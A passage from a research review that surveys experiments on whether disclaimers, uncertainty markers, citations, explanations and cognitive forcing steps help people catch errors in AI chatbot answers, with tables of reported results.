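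Researchers also disagreed about whether the prompts work for American conservatives. Researchers from both sides jointly analysed 21 studies in *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024). Accuracy prompts improved Republicans' sharing decisions in all 70 statistical models, but the effect differed significantly by party in half of the models. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, calls the overall effect small and notes that it did not appear in every study.

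Prompts attached to individual posts have had mixed results. In *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021), people who had to assess a headline's accuracy became less willing to share both true and false headlines, especially false ones, which suggests a mixture of better discernment and general caution. In *Battling the Coronavirus Infodemic Among Social Media Users in Kenya and Nigeria* (2022), interventions attached to individual headlines had no effect on sharing discernment, and the estimates were precise.

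Almost all of this research measured what people said they would share. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (Lin and Pennycook, 2024) reports two experiments that tracked what people actually shared. On Facebook, a team at its parent company Meta replaced a few ordinary advertisements with accuracy prompts in an experiment on 33 million users. Among people who had shared misinformation in the previous week, the prompt reduced the proportion who did so in the next hour by 2.6%. On Twitter, where an academic team showed people about three prompts a day, the reduction was between 3.7% and 6.3%. These are relative reductions, so a 2.6% drop would lower a rate of 10% to 9.74%.

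Accuracy prompts may also be less effective in a chatbot because they work by getting people to use what they already know. Someone who pauses over an absurd headline can often see that it is absurd, but people usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know. A user who doesn't know whether BlackRock launched a fund can't find out by thinking harder. A prompt can help such a user only if it leads them to look the claim up and what they find is good enough to expose the error.

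### Warnings about the whole answer

There is little evidence that disclaimers on AI answers improve judgement. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) describes them as ineffective even among its 52 participants, who were mostly young, highly educated and comfortable with technology. But the study relied on respondents' own ratings and did not measure whether anyone had noticed or read the disclaimer.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a Safety User Interface Bundle on Verification Intentions*, ran a larger randomised test with 200 Chinese adults aged 60 or over. Participants saw screenshots of a chatbot answering two questions, one about a service or travel decision and one about poor sleep and daytime tiredness. Half saw only the answers. The other half also saw source labels and a short panel. The panel warned that the answer might be incomplete or might not suit their circumstances,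 and recommended checking authoritative sources and consulting professionals where appropriate. The labels had generic names such as "authoritative source A" and were not real citations.

On a seven-point scale, the average intention to verify was 4.72 with the extra cues and 4.41 without them, a difference of half a standard deviation. Willingness to rely on the answer was almost the same (4.97 and 5.03). However, the questionnaire items covered checking other channels, preferring authoritative sources and consulting professionals or experienced people, which closely matches the advice in the panel, so some participants may have repeated what they had just read.

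Yu and colleagues recorded only one behaviour, whether people opened a small "source information" panel further down the survey. In the group with the extra cues, 42% opened it, compared with 27% of the others, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). People may also have opened the panel out of curiosity rather than to check anything.

The experiment could not measure overreliance or discernment because all the answers were sound. People who saw the cues rated the chatbot as slightly less trustworthy (5.20 versus 5.39). Yu and colleagues acknowledge that lower reliance in such a study may partly reflect distrust of accurate content. They also cannot tell whether the labels or the panel caused the effects, since everyone saw both or neither.

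### Marking the doubtful parts

Gosline, a research scientist at the MIT Sloan School of Management, ran an early test of markers with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture researchers had 70 hours to write two company summaries and could use as much or as little of the ChatGPT text provided as they liked (*Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2024). The test had 140 participants (Chakraborty, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*, 2024). One group saw plain text. A second saw probable errors in orange and a list of omissions in blue. A third also saw purple highlights on text that matched the prompt, databases or public sources.

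The group without highlights missed 31% more errors than the others in the first task and 10% more in the second. It noticed 17% of the omissions, compared with 54% for the group with orange and blue highlights and 48% for the group that also had purple ones. So the purple highlights did not seem to help, and people who had them took 43% longer than the group without highlights on the first task and 61% longer on the second. The extra time was not significant for the group with only orange and blue.

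The highlights came partly from people and the tool was hypothetical, so these results show what good markers might achieve. All three groups gave nearly the same answers when asked whether they were now more aware of the errors to look for. In Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline suggests that users may be overconfident about spotting errors. Alternatively, people may have relied on the highlights to find errors and learned little from them.

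Villavicencio and colleagues tested uncertainty markers that a language model had produced itself. They asked 192 Americans with degrees eight hard medical questions and showed them an AI answer to each. The AI answers were right half the time. Before deciding, participants could open links in the answer or use a Google search panel. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or a red background behind individual words that darkened as the model's uncertainty increased.

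The figures below are estimates from the study's statistical models, except d′, the measure of discernment, which is calculated from the first two rows using the usual formula.

| | No uncertainty shown | Score for whole answer | Scores for reasoning steps | Coloured words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | 83% | 77% | 82% | 89% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
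| Correct final answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |
| d′ (discernment) | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.02 |

None of the displays significantly improved accuracy. Coloured words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, although a warning would be expected to lower it. Agreement rose by similar amounts for right and wrong answers, which suggests that people became more willing to accept answers rather than better at judging them. The low d′ for the single score may be due to chance, because the effect of whether the AI was right did not differ significantly between groups.

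The clearest effect on checking was a decrease when people saw scores for reasoning steps. They opened a link on 32% of questions and searched the web on 25%, compared with 56% and 34% when they saw no uncertainty information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without going elsewhere. If so, people relied on the marker instead of doing the checks it was supposed to encourage.

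The substitution did not measurably reduce accuracy, though, which suggests many of the skipped checks would not have helped. One participant described searching carefully and feeling very confident but got only half the questions right. The markers also had limited quality. The researchers deliberately did not select answers with good uncertainty estimates, since current models are often overconfident when wrong.

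Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, used a simpler marker that is easier to get right. Their tool drew on a library of 162 documents about climate storytelling to answer questions, and its answers included word-for-word quotes. Software then searched the documents for each quote and underlined it in green for a strong match, yellow for a partial match or red for a weak one. Clicking on a quote opened the document at the relevant passage. The 26 participants, creative professionals such as journalists and film-makers, each spent 20 minutes with this version and 20 minutes with one that had only numbered citation badges.

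People hovered over citations an average of 3.5 times in the plain version and 21.4 times in the coloured version. Checking increased less than these figures suggest, because 525 of the 555 hovers in the coloured version were on the underlines, which the plain version did not have. Hovers on the badges fell to about 1.2 per person. People opened slightly more documents in the coloured version (2.6 compared with 1.8), but the difference was not significant. Only visits lasting less than 30 seconds increased significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person. Those may have been quick checks of a quote, which the direct links made easier.

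The colours drew attention to the right places. Among people who hovered on both kinds of underline, those that signalled a poor match received 3.2 hovers each, compared with 0.9 for those that signalled a good one. Xu and colleagues later checked all 84 yellow and red quotes by hand and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the model had fabricated. But a green line only means that the quote appears in the document, not that the document is right or that the AI has drawn the right conclusion from it. Trust in the tool rose from 4.58 to 5.11 on a seven-point scale, but the experiment did not measure whether people caught more errors.

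A system that can identify doubtful content could hide it instead of highlighting it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) compared the two approaches in an experiment with 148 employees of their company, IBM. Participants read ChatGPT-written biographies of little-known people, in which about 43% of the facts were wrong, and then judged whether a statement about each person was correct. They could open the person's Wikipedia page, which they had been told to treat as accurate.

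| How the biography appeared | Correct judgements | Opened Wikipedia | Trust in the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 78% | 58% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful parts highlighted | 66% | 37% | 3.23 |
| Reliable parts highlighted | 78% | 60% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful parts removed | 86% | 59% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful parts made vague | 90% | 56% | 3.87 |

Highlighting the doubtful parts did significantly worse than removing them or making them vague, though not significantly worse than leaving the text unchanged. This is surprising because human annotators had decided which facts were wrong, so anyone who treated the orange highlights as false and the rest as true should have got nearly every question right. Perhaps people did not trust the highlights or forgot where they were. They also opened Wikipedia less often, as if the highlighting made checking unnecessary, but the differences in link use were not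 significant.

The good results for hiding depend on the same perfect labels. In the version with removed text, people could reject any statement that the biography no longer contained, but this rule would fail if the system had also removed true facts. The researchers also edited the vague version by hand. Do and Geyer note that real estimates of factuality may be inaccurate. Users can still read and check a true sentence that a system highlights by mistake, but not one that it removes.

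### How people get used to warnings

Habituation is the gradual loss of response to something that keeps appearing without consequence. A new disclaimer attracts attention because it is unfamiliar, and the user may read it and even check an answer. The answer is usually right. After several such experiences, the user learns that the warning doesn't predict errors and starts to recognise it by its shape and position without reading it. Eventually the habit may extend to similar messages, including one that matters. Hospitals call a version of this problem alert fatigue, in which clinicians dismiss electronic warnings by reflex because so many have been irrelevant.

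Users are especially likely to stop paying attention to a standing disclaimer, because it appears with every answer and so gives no information about any particular one. They should pay attention to markers for longer if the markers are usually right, but this becomes harder as AI improves and there are fewer errors to find. Suppose a marker catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If 5% of claims are false, about 30% of the flagged claims are false. If only 1% are false, the same marker's figure falls to 7.5%, and users who check flagged claims will almost always find nothing wrong.

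The evidence from accuracy prompts is mixed. Pennycook and Rand found that the effect did not decline significantly as people rated successive headlines, but they measured this only within a single session. In the Facebook experiment, where people received about three prompts over three weeks, Lin and Pennycook found no detectable effect over the whole period. This is probably less because of habituation than because each reminder wears off quickly, since three prompts are hardly enough to tire people.

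The Twitter team expected habituation and tried to prevent it by using 50 videos that looked different but all mentioned accuracy. The prompts still had an effect over more than a week. But no group saw the same video every time, so the experiment cannot show whether the variety helped.

The experiments on AI prompts were much shorter. Accenture's staff had 70 hours for their two tasks, while Villavicencio and colleagues' participants took an average of 24 minutes. Yu and colleagues state that their survey could not assess habituation, and *The Transparency Trap* leaves it for future research. None of these experiments followed people for weeks, so they provide little evidence about how people respond to a disclaimer they have already seen many times.

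### When unmarked claims look verified

Markers can also affect how people treat unmarked claims. If some sentences in an answer are underlined in red, a reader may assume that the others have been checked and found sound. Researchers who study fact-checking labels on social media call this the implied truth effect. The assumption is partly reasonable, since unmarked claims are somewhat more likely to be true if the markers work at all, but readers may overestimate how much more likely.

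Suppose an answer contains 100 claims, 20 of them false, and checking a false claim always exposes the error. A user with no markers who checks 25 claims at random will find five errors on average. If a marker flags 12 of the false claims and four of the true ones, a user who checks only flagged claims will find 12 errors in 16 checks. But if the marker flags only four false claims and four true ones, the same strategy finds just four errors. The user leaves the 92 unmarked claims unchecked, even though 16 of them (17%) are false, which is barely below the 20% in the whole answer.

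Model overconfidence could explain why coloured words made people agree with the AI more often in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. When a model is overconfident, most of its words get little or no colour, even in a wrong answer, and users may take the pale background as approval. The researchers did not test this explanation.

Gosline and colleagues deliberately left some errors unhighlighted, so their study could test the risk directly. If people with highlights had missed more of these errors than people with plain text, that would have been good evidence of an implied truth effect. But the article doesn't report separate results for the unhighlighted errors.

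A designer could reduce the ambiguity by marking claims that passed a check as well as those that failed, so that an unmarked claim would be one that had not been checked. The purple highlights in the Accenture experiment worked roughly like this, but people who saw them took much longer and noticed slightly fewer omissions than people who saw only the warnings.

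## Whether reading the source helps people judge the claim

Layouts, prompts and markers that send people to sources are based on the assumption that reading a source helps people judge the claim. But people may not open a citation they see on the screen, and those who do may not understand how the source bears on the claim.

### Citations that people do not open

Citations increase trust even when nobody reads them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations, which were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

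Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. Checking meant hovering over a citation number to see the web address, so the experiment did not measure the effects of reading the source. When people checked random citations, the answers scored 7.55 for trust, about the same as answers without citations (7.73). Seeing an irrelevant address may have cancelled the trust added by having a citation. Alternatively, people may have been more likely to check answers they already distrusted.

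### Answers with sources, explanations or both

The best evidence on whether sources improve judgement comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer one question on general knowledge, one on health or law, and one in mathematics. Across the 48 cases, people agreed with ChatGPT's first response in 33 of the 34 where it was right and nine of the 13 where it was wrong. ChatGPT gave no answer in the remaining case. Participants then repeated the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling ChatGPT that it was wrong, and gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases.

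Across both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources. For example, one question asked how many grains of rice would be on the last square of a Go board if each square held twice as many as the one before. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant noticed this only after looking at the sources. In four other cases, people checked sources and still accepted a wrong answer.

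Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people, registering the design and planned analysis in advance. Participants answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each, they saw one response from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right half the time. The response could include an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), three clickable sources, both or neither. Each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once. They could open the sources but were asked not to search the web.

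The table shows the published averages, with d′ calculated from the first two rows.

| | Neither | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta when it was right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with Theta when it was wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Opened a source when Theta was right | – | – | 28.2% | 25.0% |
| Opened a source when Theta was wrong | – | – | 27.9% | 22.1% |
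| d′ (discernment) | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

A negative d′ means people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the false answer often sounded more likely. The differences between columns are therefore more informative than the values themselves.

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Sources therefore helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but only modestly. Even with sources and no explanation, people accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers.

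Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened one on all four questions that offered sources. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who were offered sources but opened none. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful. Even people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

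The sources seem to have had some effect even on people who did not open them. Participants agreed with 80.5% of wrong answers that came without sources, 75.8% of those whose sources they left unopened, and 63.0% of those whose sources they opened. They opened sources for a quarter of the wrong answers. If people who opened sources and people who did not would otherwise have agreed with wrong answers equally often, those who opened them account for only slightly more than half of the total reduction in overreliance. Seeing the web addresses may have helped the others, because the researchers collected sources separately for right and wrong answers, and some of those listed under a wrong answer may have looked out of place.

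*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, interprets the experiment as evidence that cues that make checking easier work differently from cues that make an answer look more authoritative. This distinction is useful, but a source can do both. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding sources raised people's confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, although 68% of those answers were wrong.

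Whether to show an explanation along with the sources depends on how often the AI is right. When Theta was right half the time, people answered correctly 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people's rates of agreement stayed the same, the figures would be 69.2% and 74.2%. Showing both leads to more correct answers once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, as current systems are on most ordinary questions. But users who see both also accept a larger share of the AI's errors.

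Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained evidence that the answer was wrong. For example, Theta's wrong answer about Brazil included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, but the populations it gave, 213 million and 430 million, make the share about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. This comparison rests on only three questions with contradictory explanations, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. People still usually accepted an answer when the next few sentences refuted it, so having the evidence in front of them was often not enough to make them reject it.

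### Whether a ready explanation replaces reading

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened sources slightly less often when they also had an explanation, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found a much larger difference in a fact-checking task. They showed 208 people eight claims, each with an AI's verdict of true or false and its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to open two short evidence documents within the same page. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw no explanation. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

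| | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Said they used the evidence in a decision | 68% | 71% | 65% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| d′ (discernment) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.03 |

The explanations clearly replaced some reading. But the people who opened more evidence did not make detectably better decisions. They relied on right and wrong verdicts about as often as the others, and the d′ values, calculated here from the two rows above them, are nearly identical. (The same experiment is also a chapter in a doctoral thesis, Sun (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the two publications are not independent confirmation of each other.)

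The extra reading may not have helped because the explanations quoted or summarised passages from the evidence, so people who read only the explanation had still seen some of it. People without an explanation may also have only skimmed some of the extra evidence they opened, since they were no more likely to say they had used the evidence in a decision. And with about 70 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit.

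Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily cause overreliance when people have access to the evidence. That is a fair reading, but every group had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much the evidence itself helped. A careful person might also choose to do more research even when the verdict seems right, so that choice does not necessarily mean they rejected the verdict. The high rate of reading may not carry over to ordinary chatbots, because participants could see the evidence without leaving the page and their only task was to judge the AI's verdict.

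Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that explanations did more harm when people could not see the source. They gave 162 people a table of details, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. To check them, one group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs closest in wording to the AI's answer, and a third had a language model's explanation.

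Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the group with explanations accepted far more answers and missed significantly more errors. The last three rows of this table are calculated from the first two, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
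| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| d′ (discernment) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The explanations seem mainly to have made people more willing to accept an answer, rather than worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the d′ for that group is imprecise, because they accepted almost every right answer and small changes in a rate near 100% greatly alter d′. By the same calculation, people with explanations would make more correct judgements overall than those with the full article if fewer than about 18% of the answers were wrong. They would still miss most of the wrong answers, which matters if their job is to find errors.

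The experiment's design probably exaggerated the danger of explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong instead. Participants who trusted it believed what they had been told about its role. An AI instructed to find errors might have helped them more.

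Accuracy was similar in all three groups for simple details, such as a location. For answers that combined information from several parts of an article, such as a list of threats or a summary of the findings, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with an AI explanation, who accepted these complex answers especially often. People who saw three paragraphs accepted complex answers less often than those with the full article, perhaps because the paragraphs left out information they needed. Irons and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it is only preliminary evidence that complex answers make reliance worse.

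These results suggest that a ready explanation does replace reading, but the harm depends on what it replaces. In the fact-checking experiment, people could compare an explanation with the documents it quoted, and some said they had spotted errors in the AI's logic that way. People given an explanation in Irons and colleagues' experiment had nothing to compare it with.

### How often AI citations fail to support their claims

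Kim and colleagues used sources that were real and mostly accurate, but people who check AI answers in practice will often find that a citation does not support the claim. The largest measurement of this is in *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which put 11,200 questions from online expert communities to ten models with web search and compared 761,495 citations with the text of the cited pages. A language model made the comparisons, and its judgements agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample. In 30.6% of cases, the answer seriously misrepresented the page or made a claim that the page did not contain. The rate ranged from 12.3% for one of Anthropic's Claude Haiku models to 44.9% for the worst model.

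In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and used a small model to check whether the pages cited in its AI Overviews supported each statement. The model classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported, but it was stricter than human coders. After correcting for this, they estimate that 56.7% were supported, with a margin of error from 45% to 69%. Factual claims with no citation made up 20.8% of all statements in the summaries.

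Agnoli and colleagues cite a more favourable audit of simpler, non-medical searches, in which only 11% of claims lacked support. The results depend partly on how difficult the questions are, how strict the judge is, and which pages the researchers could read. Seo and colleagues retrieved only 58% of the distinct web addresses, and the missing ones were often forums. Overall, between a tenth and almost half of citations appear to fail, depending on the system and the subject, with rates closer to the upper end for difficult questions. Most of the models that Seo and colleagues tested now have successors, but the Google data are less than three months old.

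A citation can also fail because it points to the wrong page. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek use search results, and found that a fair number of claims came from pages the chatbot had retrieved but not cited. A user who opened the citations for such a claim would find no support for it and could not tell whether the chatbot had made it up.

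Some people treat a missing citation as a warning. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 29 participants wrote that they had rejected answers without sources, and one called the absence of links "a red flag". Evidence is mixed on whether answers without citations are less accurate. Agnoli and colleagues found that overviews without citations scored about as well for accuracy and completeness as those with them. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, however, answers to questions in Hindi had the lowest citation rate and lower accuracy, possibly because the chatbots' searches had found too little material.

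### A real source that does not support the claim

In one example from the Google data, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The AI Overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the pages it cited gave that advice. A parent who read them all would learn that the sources did not support the advice, but not whether it was wrong.

People may treat a source's failure to support a claim as proof that the claim is wrong. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave people quiz answers with sources that were either relevant or unrelated. When participants looked at an answer's source, they accepted the answer 58% of the time if the source was relevant and 16% if it was unrelated. But half of the answers were right with either kind of source, so participants must have rejected many right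 answers because the source was unrelated.

The study was a pilot with six participants, and its figures are hard to reconcile. They imply that when people did not open the source, they accepted nearly all the answers with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, even though they had no obvious way to tell the two apart.

When a cited source doesn't support a claim, a user's confidence in the claim should fall only to the extent that citations fail more often for false claims than for true ones. Suppose that 10 of 100 claims are false, and that citations fail for 60% of the false claims and 30% of the true ones. A user who checks every citation will find 33 unsupported claims, six false and 27 true. An unsupported claim then has an 18% chance of being false, compared with 10% for claims in general. This justifies looking further, but a user who rejected every unsupported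 claim would reject 27 true claims to avoid six false ones.

The Google data look more like that last case. Agnoli and colleagues found practically no correlation (0.01) between the share of supported statements in each overview and its accuracy, as scored against criteria written by physicians. They suggest that the model may answer largely from its training, or write an answer first and find citations afterwards. Amani and colleagues, however, report poor factual accuracy among claims that had no basis in any of the search results. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns whole answers and the pages they cite, while the second concerns individual claims and everything the chatbot found. A claim missing from its cited page may still be on another page, but one that appears nowhere is more suspect, and a user has to search beyond the citation to tell which kind it is.

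### A source that is itself wrong

Reading a source that contains the same error as the AI's answer will probably make people more confident in the error. None of the four main experiments here tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from Yazan and colleagues, who found that visiting more web pages did not help people when the chatbot had repeated a common error from search results.

The user then has to judge both whether the source supports the claim and whether it is a good source, and the answers can differ. Seo and colleagues rated whether each source's type suited the subject, so a personal blog would be unsuitable for a medical question. They found that 27.1% of citations were unsuitable, and the rate nearly doubled for most models on subjects such as health and finance. The models that represented their sources most faithfully were often not the ones that chose the best sources.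 Claude Haiku misrepresented only 12.3% of its sources, but 30.1% were unsuitable. For GPT-5, the figures were 42.3% and 8.0%. Someone who only checked whether each page supported the claim would therefore prefer Claude Haiku, and might not notice how often its sources were unsuitable.

The type of source is only a rough guide, since a blog can be right and an official page out of date. The usual signs of a credible web page are not much better guides. Agnoli and colleagues scored pages on whether they named their authors, gave dates, listed references and disclosed funding. Overviews that cited pages with more of these features were very slightly less accurate and complete (a correlation of −0.05). A separate score, based partly on whether a page had a qualified author or reviewer or came from an official or academic body, had a weak positive correlation with accuracy and completeness (0.10).

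When people cannot identify a source, they look for other signs of credibility. Warren and colleagues withheld source names in their fact-checking experiment and told participants to treat all the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many still complained that they could not fully trust it. Some tried to guess a document's origin from its format and language, and many took statistics as a sign of credibility. Statistics would be a poor guide to judging AI answers, because a false answer can include precise figures as easily as a true one.

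### A source that the reader cannot assess

Readers sometimes need expertise to see whether an accurate, relevant source supports a claim. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) reports on AI systems that received research papers and assessed whether earlier work had already addressed a given research question. In 38 cases, a system described a supplied paper as a near match for the question, but independent checks rejected 26 of these claims. Someone new to the field who opened one of these papers might see the right topic and many of the right terms, conclude that the AI was correct, and miss an important difference, perhaps in the method or in exactly what the researchers measured.

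The AI systems were fairly good at finding these mistakes when they checked their own claims, rejecting 21 of the 26 wrong ones and keeping nine of the 12 correct ones. A reader without expertise might therefore do better to ask for a second check than to read the paper, though they would still be relying on an AI's judgement. Irons and colleagues' experiment shows how badly this can go when the check is really an attempt to justify the answer.

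Another approach is to present the evidence in a form the reader can understand. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a product manager who asks a chatbot about visitors to an online shop. The chatbot reports that 31.3% of users abandon their purchase between adding an item to the cart and starting the checkout, but does not say whether this is a share of all visitors or only of those who put something in their cart. The answer is in the code behind the calculation, which the manager cannot read.

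Law and colleagues built a chatbot that shows the steps instead. When the user points at the figure, a panel shows that the analysis covered mobile visitors from South Africa, 67.3% of whom added an item to their cart and 36% of whom reached the checkout. The difference is 31.3% of these visitors, or almost half of those who added an item.

Two experiments with 90 people each tested this design. In the first, every claim was correct, and people who could see the steps rated the claims as more accurate than people who saw no explanation did. In the second, some claims contained errors, and people who could see the steps rated the false claims as less accurate than people who saw code or no explanation did. Better discernment would produce this pattern, but the two results come from separate experiments with different tasks. Participants also rated how accurate the claims seemed rather than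 deciding whether to act on them.

Law and colleagues' panel and the explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment both save the reader from going through the original material. But the panel records calculations that software carried out, while the explanations were arguments that a model wrote to support an answer. The panel can still mislead if the chatbot ran the wrong analysis, such as one that left out visitors who used a computer. The steps would show the omission, but only a reader who knew that those visitors mattered would see a problem.

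## Making users decide, ask or wait before they see the AI's answer

People usually read an AI's answer before they look at any warning, source or explanation. Some designs therefore hold the answer back until the user has made a guess, asked for it or waited. Others show the answer but get the user to reason about it before accepting it. Researchers call these steps cognitive forcing functions. They interrupt quick judgement at the moment of decision, in the hope that the user will think the problem through.

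The idea comes from medicine, where the emergency physician Pat Croskerry wrote about "cognitive forcing strategies" in 2003. According to research reviewed in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), doctors often misdiagnose patients because of bias or because they put the facts together badly, not because they lack knowledge. Medical schools can teach doctors about these biases, but the doctors then have to remember the lesson. A forcing function instead builds a step into the diagnosis, such as a checklist, a "time-out" or a rule that the doctor must exclude an alternative. For example, a doctor who suspects a pulled muscle in a patient with chest pain might have to say why it is not a heart attack. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching did.

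### How each step might work

Buçinca and colleagues wanted people to read an AI's explanations more critically. They argue that people usually form a general view of how competent the AI is, rather than assessing each explanation. Simply being shown an explanation can make that view more favourable. People who have already thought about the problem should be more likely to notice when an explanation doesn't fit.

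When people decide first, the AI's answer cannot anchor their initial judgement, and they can still change their minds after seeing it. If the two answers differ, they may also wonder why and read the AI's explanation more closely. But if they made the same mistake as the AI, they have no such reason to look again.

When people have to ask for the AI's answer, they first see a button such as "See AI's suggestion". They may pay more attention to an answer they chose to see. They may also resist it less, because unrequested advice that contradicts their own view can put them off. Less resistance would help when the AI is right but could increase overreliance when it is wrong. Buçinca and colleagues consider the button a light form of forcing. Someone who presses it at once has done no more thinking than someone who saw the answer from the start.

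A delay gives people time to form a hypothesis to compare with the AI's explanation, but it doesn't make them form one.

A partial explanation shows people the AI's suggestion but only some of its reasoning, so they have to work out the rest. As they do, they may discover that the reasoning doesn't lead to the suggestion. But because they see the suggestion from the start, it can still anchor their judgement.

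In an early test with a language model in 2024, Katherine Collins and colleagues made users click an extra time to see the model's answers on certain topics. People looked at fewer answers on those topics, and their accuracy changed little. They also behaved differently on topics without the extra click, so such friction may affect more than the cases it is meant for. Models have improved a great deal since then, so people who skip an answer today probably lose more.

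### The meal experiment

Buçinca and colleagues ran the founding experiment on forcing functions for AI advice, with 199 US adults. For each photo of a meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour from another list of about ten. Random guessing would get the first part right about 10% of the time and both parts about 1%.

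The simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the second most carbohydrates. For instance, it might miss the rice on a plate and suggest replacing the carrots. Participants could therefore spot the error by looking at the photo, without outside research.

Each person used two of six designs, chosen at random. One of the six had no AI. Two gave plain explanations, which immediately listed the best replacements with their estimated carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour. One of these two also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. The three forcing designs used the same explanations, but before seeing them people had to make a decision, press a button or wait 30 seconds, depending on the design. During the wait, they saw a message that the AI was processing the image.

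| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Agreed with the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the best ingredient and replacement, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Chose both when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

When the AI was wrong, people found the right ingredient more than three times as often with forcing as with plain explanations, and they agreed with the wrong advice less often. But people without any AI did far better on the same meals. Compared with them, accuracy was 41 percentage points lower with plain explanations and 22 points lower with forcing, so forcing reduced the drop by a little under half.

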